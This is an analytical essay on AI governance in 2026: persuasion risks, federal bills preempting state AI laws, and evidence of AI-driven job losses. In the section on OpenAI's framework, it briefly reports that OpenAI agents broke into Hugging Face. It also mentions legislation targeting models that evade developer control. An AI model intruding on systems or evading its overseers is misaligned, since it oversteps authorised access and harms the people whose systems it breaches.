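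Mowshowitz objects that persuasion may keep people from correcting the harm it does. People who notice that a factory is poisoning them will usually want it to stop, but people persuaded by an AI may see nothing to correct and may resist anyone who tries. A model with critical persuasive ability could even convince people that it had no such ability, and Mowshowitz thinks the problem would begin well below that level. He accepts that the persuasion OpenAI has in mind is ordinary and reversible, but doesn't expect it to stay that way.

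The objection depends on how strong and how uniform the persuasion is. If rival campaigns use equally good models, each can undo some of the other's work, much as advertisers do now. Correction becomes harder if most people rely on one or two models that push in the same direction, or if the persuasion reaches officials and journalists, who would normally raise the alarm. These possibilities don't show that the harm would be permanent, but they mean that the prediction that society can fix it later needs evidence.

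### Measuring a change of opinion

Some of that evidence exists, because researchers can test persuasion much as they test drugs. They ask people for their opinions, randomly assign some of them to talk to a model, and then ask again.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much 19 models changed the opinions of 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. They estimated that a model set up to be as persuasive as possible would move opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. Additional training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and instructions to the model by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. Among the participants they contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the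 original effect remained. If the effect of the most persuasive setup faded at the same rate, about six of its 16 points would remain after a month.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates that weren't a draw.

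These effects are large for a short conversation but far below OpenAI's critical level, at which a model could convince almost anyone. They also fade, which supports OpenAI's view that the harm is reversible for now. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study. Most voters may never spend ten minutes arguing with a political chatbot, or they may talk to one every day for years, so a single experiment can't show whether the effects would be smaller or larger outside the study.

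The results weaken the argument that persuasion is too hard to measure. An evaluator can compare models, try different instructions and set a threshold. A model that shifts answers in a survey may not be able to change the result of an election, but biological tests have a similar limitation. OpenAI tests whether a model can help with five stages of a biological attack, from the idea for a weapon to its release. A high score doesn't show that anyone will want to attack, obtain the materials and succeed.

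OpenAI accepts even more uncertainty for self-improvement. It describes the danger as a "hard-to-track" acceleration in AI capabilities with consequences that are hard to predict, but still tracks the risk with thresholds such as whether a model helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. A capability test can therefore be useful even when nobody can measure the eventual harm, and this applies to persuasion about as well as it does to self-improvement.

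### Measuring a decline in public knowledge

A society can also become worse at working out what is true without anyone running a campaign. People may stop checking answers, hear fewer opposing views, or come to trust whatever a familiar assistant tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which is one possible way this could happen. But they measured claims in a conversation, and showing that a whole country knew less as a result would take a different kind of study.

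*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), a position paper from Arizona State University, explains why such harms are easy to miss. In its example, someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and a reviewer would approve all of them. But over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the user likes and make the alternatives harder to consider, so any harm would come from the direction of the whole exchange.

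They describe three obstacles. A gradual change leaves no striking event or dangerous answer to inspect. Its cause is hard to identify, because a lonely person may use a chatbot more, and heavier use may make them lonelier. It's also hard to measure, since researchers must choose an outcome, a starting point and a time period, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly. Research on teenagers found that social media use was associated with better moods for some, worse moods for others, and little change for the rest.

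Two studies that Li and colleagues discuss show how much study design matters. In one, researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and found no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but they may already have differed from the others. In the other, three weeks with a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfying they found their real social interactions. Experiments can therefore detect slow effects, at least in individuals over a few weeks.

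Measuring AI's effects on a society is even harder than measuring its effects on individuals, and Li and colleagues mostly don't attempt it. If researchers gave 5,000 people an AI assistant for three years and asked another 5,000 to do without, the second group would still read articles that AI had helped to write and talk to friends who used it. If AI had damaged public debate, both groups would suffer, so comparing them would show little difference. Researchers could compare countries or periods instead, but elections, wars and changes in the news business would also affect the results.

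Long studies also fit poorly with developers' release schedules. OpenAI's 2025 framework emphasises automated tests because the company releases models more and more often. A study that followed people for a year would finish after several newer models had replaced the one being studied. The difficulty of measuring "epistemic decline", researchers' term for a society's worsening ability to form true beliefs, is therefore a good reason not to use it as a pre-release threshold. That difficulty doesn't justify ignoring the subject, and Li and colleagues rightly point out that difficulty in detecting a harm isn't evidence that the harm is absent.

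They suggest measuring what developers can observe. Before release, evaluators could run long simulated conversations and check whether a model becomes more certain about something without new evidence, or uses a weakness the user mentioned weeks earlier. Simulated users can show how the model behaves but not what happens to people, so companies would also need to study real users after release. Li and colleagues would require more evidence for a permanent personal adviser than for a tool that does one isolated task. They also warn that collecting conversations to protect users could invade their privacy.

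### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic treated persuasion

When OpenAI dropped persuasion, Mowshowitz complained that the other leading companies' frameworks had never included it. Google DeepMind changed that in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Its threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The definition is still narrow because it focuses on misuse and severe harm, but the addition shows that a company can fit persuasion into a framework based on capability thresholds.

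Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because the company thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. This is the plainest form of the measurability defence, and it is easier to hold a company to than OpenAI's explanation because better research would remove the reason for leaving persuasion out.

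### Manipulation returns as a legal duty

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's law and the EU code. The document includes harmful manipulation because that is one of the EU's four specified systemic risks. It defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with examples such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework still leaves persuasion out, and when announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

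The new coverage of manipulation is thin. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the risk area is so new. This explanation is strange because OpenAI had published four levels of persuasion in 2023, and because it wrote tiers for loss of control even though most of those are exploratory too.

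The EU code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks. OpenAI has published only a summary of what it prepares for the EU, so the full version may contain more. But OpenAI says in the summary that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks and is in the "early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation.

OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before it. This is reasonable for organised campaigns, because a propagandist may use hundreds of accounts to write messages that look harmless individually, and the company can find the pattern only once people are using the model. Monitoring would be much less help with a model that people can download and run themselves. It would also miss a slow change in what users believe if nobody was trying to manipulate them, a harm that the document's definition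 of manipulation doesn't cover.

OpenAI may change its Preparedness Framework again. On 18 August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Astra had shown signs of critical cyber capabilities, the company said it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite. OpenAI's announcement was about monitoring, alignment and security, and didn't mention persuasion.

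OpenAI did not appear to have published the new version by early December. It was still using the April 2025 framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for the safety evidence developers should produce before they continue training a model, but this may be a separate document.

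The closest thing to a replacement is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, which describes safeguards for each stage from training to public release. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), lists four things that OpenAI's investigators look for after a release, none of them persuasion: cyberattacks, biological misuse, attempts to copy its models, and misbehaviour by the models themselves.

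## Draft federal laws that cover catastrophe and limit state AI laws

A harm left out of a safety framework or a frontier AI law can still be illegal under other laws. Defenders of narrow scope often argue that catastrophic-risk rules can therefore keep to a short list, because discrimination, consumer, labour and competition law deal with the rest. Since 2025, however, members of Congress have drafted AI bills that would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, so this argument now depends partly on which state laws would remain enforceable.

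### What the defence requires

In the United States, an employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whether a manager or a program makes the decision. Consumer law forbids companies from deceiving people about their chatbots. Competition law applies to rivals who fix prices through shared software, and labour law protects staff who organise against automated monitoring. Regulators and courts have interpreted these laws for decades, and the remedies suit the harm. For example, a rejected applicant can win back pay, which helps her more than a discussion of discrimination in a developer's risk assessment would.

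General laws also apply to more companies than frontier laws, which typically cover only the largest models. Hiring software may run on a much smaller model, so adding discrimination to the definition of catastrophe would give a few large developers a second duty without changing the duties of many companies that make hiring tools.

The defence works only if the other laws exist, apply to whoever could prevent the harm, and remain in force. Job loss is the harm these laws cover least, because US law generally lets an employer replace workers with software. Discrimination law mainly binds the employer who uses a tool, so a developer whose model spreads the same bias through many tools may have no legal obligation to the applicants.

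Laws also need enforcement. Biased screening is often unintentional, so its victims rely on the rule against disparate impact, which can make a practice illegal because of its unequal effects. In the April 2025 executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing that rule a low priority. Applicants can still sue, but few know that software rejected them, let alone that it rejected others like them.

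States can fill some of these gaps with their own laws. Congress can override those laws with a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption, but it can also let states set stricter rules. For example, states may set a minimum wage higher than the federal one.

The bluntest attempt at preemption was a clause in the 2025 budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing regulations that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as the libertarian magazine Reason reported. States could not have enforced their rules on hiring software, and no federal rule would have replaced them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" that November and signed an executive order to pursue it a month later, according to WLF (2026), the blog of the Washington Legal Foundation. The blog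 predicted that preemption would still need a bipartisan compromise in Congress.

### The House discussion draft of June 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 clause, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered such a compromise on 4 June 2026. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have made frontier developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits, all to control catastrophic risk. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), a commentary for the research institute LawAI, found that the drafters had copied some of the transparency provisions almost verbatim from California's SB 53.

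The draft dealt with slower harms separately from its duties to prevent catastrophe. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, lists disclosure requirements for AI-related mass layoffs among the draft's provisions. Another section of the draft concerned labour market data.

For three years, the draft would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". "Development" covered what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft exempted laws that apply to everyone, and also "post-deployment activities", an exemption Bullock calls somewhat opaque.

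Under the draft, a court could well have refused to enforce a state law that made developers test models for racial bias before selling them to makers of hiring software, because the law would apply only to AI and require testing before deployment. The draft's preemption clause covered state laws about any harm, but its own safety duties covered only a short list of catastrophic harms, so they would not have replaced the bias test. A state could still have regulated employers who used the software, but employers can't retrain the model.

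Commentators disagreed on how many state laws the clause would displace. Some thought it would affect only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Bullock thought a court would probably read it more broadly. He called the clause's phrase "specifically regulating" relatively narrow, but no existing preemption law uses it, so there is no firm precedent for predicting its scope. He considered the federal rules the best yet proposed but thought the preemption clause made the draft worse than nothing. He wrote that if the clause displaced only the three frontier laws, most AI safety advocates would support the draft or stay neutral, and so would others who opposed it, such as child safety groups.

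Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the federal rules did not justify preempting states' power to pass their own safeguards, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026). McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that a House Democratic commission on AI also found the draft inadequate. Policy analysts had warned in April that preemption could weaken protection for workers and consumers by creating a ceiling instead of a baseline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

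### The case for one national rule

The draft's supporters argued for uniformity. In a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said the country risked falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so it can't easily build a different version for each state. If it builds every model to satisfy the strictest large state, that state's legislators in effect make policy for people in other states, who can't vote them out.

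Bullock supports federal rules for a different reason. He says states lack the staff and legal powers to regulate frontier developers well. Illinois requires audits, but its law doesn't explicitly give any agency the power to write detailed rules for auditors. Developers pay the auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete for their business by being undemanding. In California, Elon Musk's xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. The federal Department of Commerce could set minimum standards for both audits and frameworks.

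These are good reasons to pass a federal law but weaker reasons to displace state laws. Uniformity is least urgent for the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, which the sponsors most clearly meant to replace. Those laws are already nearly identical, so a developer can satisfy all three with much the same documents. State laws on hiring tools and chatbots are more likely to conflict, but the sponsors mostly wanted to keep those. Bullock's argument about capacity could also support a federal minimum standard that states can add to.

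### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which leaves out the June draft's provisions on layoffs and labour data. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the single-incident requirement, with small changes such as adding cyber weapons. Biased screening, job loss, turbine exhaust and most chatbot deaths would fall outside this definition for the same reasons as in California.

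Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act would also use the definition to decide when the government may stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. A developer that violated an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day.

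A narrow definition of catastrophe is easier to defend for the power to suspend a model than for a duty to publish. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls in a way that, by Bullock's account, forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public. He doubts that the controls were designed for such a case and notes that the company had no due process. An administration could invent damage to public knowledge much more easily than fifty deaths from a single incident, so if such damage were enough for a suspension, it could stop a model because its answers were embarrassing.

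The same reasoning doesn't justify the bill's test for audits. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed auditor to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines that level as the point where a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the auditor may weigh benefits of every kind against catastrophic harm alone.

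Suppose a model would save employers $20 billion a year, cost workers $19 billion a year in lost wages, and carry an expected catastrophic loss of $2 billion a year. The auditor would compare $20 billion with $2 billion and approve the model. If the lost wages counted, the harms would total $21 billion and exceed the benefits. Since the bill doesn't define "benefits", an auditor could subtract the lost wages from the savings first, but nothing requires it. A law can reasonably leave job loss to other rules, but it is harder to justify counting the money employers save by cutting jobs while ignoring the wages workers lose.

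The preemption clause is much narrower than June's but lacks its three-year limit. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

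States would keep laws that don't target AI developers, and could regulate businesses that use AI through consumer protection, civil rights and privacy law. They could also protect minors and set rules for their own governments' use of AI. The hypothetical bias test for developers would probably survive too, because bias is not a catastrophic risk under the bill. A state needs an exception only if its law falls within one of the three areas, so the test could survive even if the exception for civil rights laws doesn't cover duties on model evaluation, as a developer might argue.

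The narrow definition is useful to people worried about slow harms because states can still regulate every harm that Congress leaves out, as long as the preemption clause uses the same definition as the federal duties. The disclosure and auditing clauses mostly follow this principle.

The clause on incident reporting extends beyond catastrophes. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its examples include the failure of a safety measure, whether or not a catastrophe was possible. If a state required developers to report every adult suicide linked to a chatbot, they could argue that Congress had displaced the law, even though the federal bill would probably not require them to report those deaths. The exception for minors would save only the part of a state law that covers children. The clause also protects developers of every kind of AI model, while the federal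 reporting duty applies only to frontier developers. A court might read the clause more narrowly because its heading refers to "frontier AI", but Congress could easily clarify the wording.

The sponsors described the narrow focus as an advantage. Representative Scott Franklin praised a "targeted approach" that spared start-ups, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill "only the first step" and said it had to be something this Congress could pass and the president would sign. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was only partly satisfied, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates.

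### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been giving to lawmakers. *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (Novara Media, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes California's thresholds and the single-incident requirement. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*).

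Independent evaluators would assess developers and their models and have 72 hours to report a catastrophic risk to the Department of Commerce. To block the model, the department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

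The draft would displace the same three state frontier laws that the FRONTIER Act would. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Nat Purser, of the AI auditing organisation AVERI, wanted any federal law that displaced state ones to create rules that could change over time. Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, and evaluators could certify themselves.

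*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that common federal standards made sense for public disclosure of testing and for incident reporting. He took the risk thresholds from California law but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. He wanted a court to decide whether to block a model because a government could abuse that substantial power. He also gave a political reason for preemption: some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't constrain regulation.

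Cimino cited nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as areas where federal rules already displace state ones. But states lose power in those fields because a strong federal regulator has taken over. The federal government licenses each nuclear reactor and reviews high-risk devices before anyone can sell them. Self-certified evaluators would be much weaker than those regulators, so the comparison supports Anthropic's stated principle better than it supports the draft.

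Anthropic's critics mostly wanted stronger protection against catastrophe. In the accounts by Hashim, Mowshowitz and Novara Media, no critic objected that the draft left out jobs or discrimination. One reason may be that the draft would leave in place many of the laws on other harms. Cimino said states could still protect children and whistleblowers, and that the draft preserved state common law on liability, so a family could presumably still sue over a chatbot death.

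A reported provision in Anthropic's draft could weaken this protection. According to TechSpot, it would prevent any other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. If that applied regardless of the agency's reason, a consumer regulator might be unable to halt a chatbot that deceived its users. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because its similar provision covers only actions taken on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Cimino said Anthropic's draft wouldn't affect the government's other national security powers or export controls, but a consumer regulator couldn't use those to halt the chatbot.

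After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino wanted to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models.

| | House draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
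| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Laws governing frontier AI, and state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| State laws spared | General laws; some rules on activity after deployment | General laws; rules for businesses that use AI; protection of minors; state governments' own use of AI | Protection of children; whistleblower laws; common law on liability |
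| Duty on developers to test for bias | Probably displaced | Probably spared | Unclear |
| Progress | Sponsors replaced it with the July bill | In House committees | Anthropic promised revisions |

### Bills with a wider idea of danger

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is the clearest alternative to these definitions. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they take part. Its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, as well as loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for any of these.

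The erosion of labour markets is hard to describe as an "incident", and testers would struggle to find it in one model. But the programme would collect evidence for Congress about how likely such harms are, and officials could at least ask a developer which occupations its model was likely to affect. The FRONTIER Act would not require any developer to explain this.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a different approach in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers who broke the rules could face 20 years in prison, according to TechSpot. Because the ban depends on what a system can do, regulators would not have to show that the system threatened 50 lives in one incident.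 The ban could prevent gradual disempowerment as well as a sudden disaster, if either came from superintelligence. It would do little about biased screening by the ordinary models that employers already use.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The Senate sent Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to its Commerce Committee. Narrower bills did no better. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the FRONTIER Act's referral to two House committees on the day of its introduction and no progress after that. Most bills in Congress never leave committee, and none of these bills reached a floor vote that could show which provisions reduced its support.

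The breadth of the bills' restrictions may also have mattered. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would restrict deployment and the Sanders-Casar bill would ban whole kinds of system, so developers had strong reasons to oppose both, whatever harms they listed. In *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Reason magazine objected to the range of systems the Sanders-Casar bill covered and reported that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This is some evidence that a sweeping ban is hard to pass, but little evidence about whether it would be hard to add labour markets to a reporting duty.

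Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, and take control in January 2027. Pending bills expire with the old Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. In June, his administration was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and he has long wanted to override state laws. Any federal law passed before 2029 may therefore have to preempt some state laws.

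If so, its wording could matter more for slow harms than the federal definition of catastrophe does. Congress could limit the FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting clause to catastrophic risk, as the draft already does for most of the other two clauses, without adding any harms to the federal list. States could then require reports of adult deaths linked to chatbots, and developers would still have one national rule for catastrophes.

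## Job losses from AI and the laws that might cover them

People who want AI risk rules to cover only catastrophes would leave job losses to other laws, but an employer who replaces staff with software usually doesn't break those laws. How much this matters depends on how many jobs AI is eliminating. By late 2026, economists had several ways to estimate that number, and most of the evidence concerned people who were never hired rather than people who were laid off.

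### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds training, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued (31.9 million rather than 33.4 million). Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

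The result depends heavily on which trend is used. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, got about twice as many by extending the trend of 2015 to 2019. Those years had no recession, whereas the longer period includes the slump after 2008. The two calculations may also cover slightly different industries.

Neither figure measures AI's effect. The November researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Levanon replies that the effects of that boom should fade, but the gap was still widening in early 2026. He adds that the information sector, the one closest to "tech", accounts for less than a tenth of the gap. That is a good reason to doubt that over-hiring explains everything, but other lasting changes, such as moving office work abroad, could also widen the gap. Axios' *The office job decline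 may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) points out that the decline in office jobs also began long before AI threatened widespread losses.

RAISE US is a training organisation, so it has a stake in how many workers need retraining. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). This doesn't make the estimate wrong, and the researchers were open about its limits.

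Goldman Sachs economists used a much narrower measure and found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A job enters this count only if an employer announces the cut and names AI as the reason, so the count misses every vacancy that a company quietly leaves empty. It could also include cuts that companies made for other reasons but blamed on AI because that sounded better to investors.

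Monthly figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, suggest that employers' claims about AI causing job cuts are unreliable. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. A 97% drop in five months is too large to reflect a change in how useful AI is, so the numbers probably depend on a few large announcements and on what companies find convenient to say.

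Goldman also modelled AI's net effect on jobs in affected industries and put it at a loss of about 11,000 a month as of June. Even at that rate for all 42 months since May 2023, the total would be 462,000, less than a third of the 1.5 million. The true total is probably lower, because far fewer companies used AI in 2023. Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers could take them.

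### Isolating AI's effect on hiring

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, come much closer to separating AI's effects from those of other factors. They studied 5,414 multinational companies that already used GitHub to store and manage their code. In January 2023, GitHub started selling these companies Copilot, an AI assistant that writes and explains code. Comparing buyers with non-buyers would have been misleading because the buyers had already been hiring more people.

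The researchers instead used the timing of each company's GitHub contract reviews, which follow a regular schedule set before Copilot existed. Buying a new product is easier during a review, when the company's lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers are already meeting. Companies with early reviews therefore tended to adopt Copilot earlier, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

A year after a review, companies were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month than companies that had not yet had one. Departures did not measurably increase. Reviews before Copilot's launch did not reduce technical hiring, and later reviews did not reduce the hiring of accountants, so annual budgeting or a general hiring freeze is unlikely to explain the drop.

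The review made a company only about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot, so the effect on companies that adopted because of it must have been larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that these companies cut quarterly technical hiring by 29%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%. The 7.6% figure is therefore safer to rely on, though it is only just statistically significant.

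The decline affected junior workers in the jobs that involve the most coding. At companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers held steady.

The study covers one product at large companies, and applicants they turned away may have found work elsewhere. Its data end in June 2025, before the far more capable coding agents of 2026, so the effect may have grown since. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Economic conditions unrelated to AI explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022, a secondary result that may be the study's most useful for judging the 1.5 million figure. If AI explains at most half of the fall in hiring for programming, which it is unusually good at, it probably explains less in most other office work.

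*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers a wider range of occupations, using monthly payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American employees. It finds no sign of job losses across the whole economy. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment of this age group in the most exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

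Brynjolfsson and his colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they adjust for education, and the two groups of occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT existed. Young workers in the same kinds of jobs also fell behind after the 2001 and 2008 recessions, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026). But the losses are greatest where people use AI to do a task for them and much smaller where they use it to help them do the task, a pattern that high interest rates wouldn't obviously produce.

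Meng and Chen show that the studies finding no effect on employment offer only weak reassurance. Workers say generative AI saves them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. If employers turned every saved hour into job cuts, a workforce of 150 million would lose between 2.1 and 3.3 million jobs. Meng and Chen tested whether two standard comparisons of American employment could rule out losses on that scale, and under their assumptions, neither could.

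AI has reduced hiring of junior programmers at large companies, and probably of young people in some other office jobs. Goldman's model suggests a total in the low hundreds of thousands. Nobody has shown whether AI caused most of the 1.5 million shortfall.

### Who loses most

Young people lose most from the fall in hiring. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026. The share barely changed in the economy as a whole.

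Once laid off, however, older workers are affected more than younger ones. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research on people who had lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025. They took about a month longer to find work than other laid-off workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The extra delay was about five weeks for workers aged 35 and over, and three weeks for younger ones.

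Earlier technologies had similar effects. Goldman used records going back to 1979 and found that people who lost jobs to technology had slower wage growth than other laid-off workers for years afterward. Over ten years, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the rest. Someone who has spent 25 years learning one company's claims system has more to lose than a recent graduate, because fewer employers will pay for what she knows.

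The effect on people with different incomes is less clear. Goldman sees the losses so far in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of tech, which include plenty of well-paid work. But *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey, puts more than 70% of the jobs in declining occupations in the lower-paid 40% of the workforce, mainly in office support, retail and transport. It puts about 60% of the growth in the best-paid 40%. Most of the growing jobs require a certificate or other credential, and only about one in seven of the affected workers could move into one of these jobs with little or no retraining. The forecast covers every kind of automation and other economic trends, so it is little evidence of AI's effects to date, but it suggests that the losses could shift toward lower-paid workers.

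Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that women, on average, work in occupations more exposed to AI than men do. Some exposed workers become more productive and keep their jobs, but statisticians should still track the difference in exposure between women and men.

### A billion dollars in lost wages

California's frontier law treats more than $1 billion of property loss as catastrophic. For comparison, if each of the 1.5 million missing jobs would have paid $70,000 a year, the missing wages would come to $105 billion a year. If AI were responsible for about 14,300 of those jobs, or less than 1%, its share would pass $1 billion. At the rate Goldman estimated in June, AI removes that many jobs in about six weeks.

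None of this would count in California, where lost wages aren't property losses, even if AI's share were 100%.

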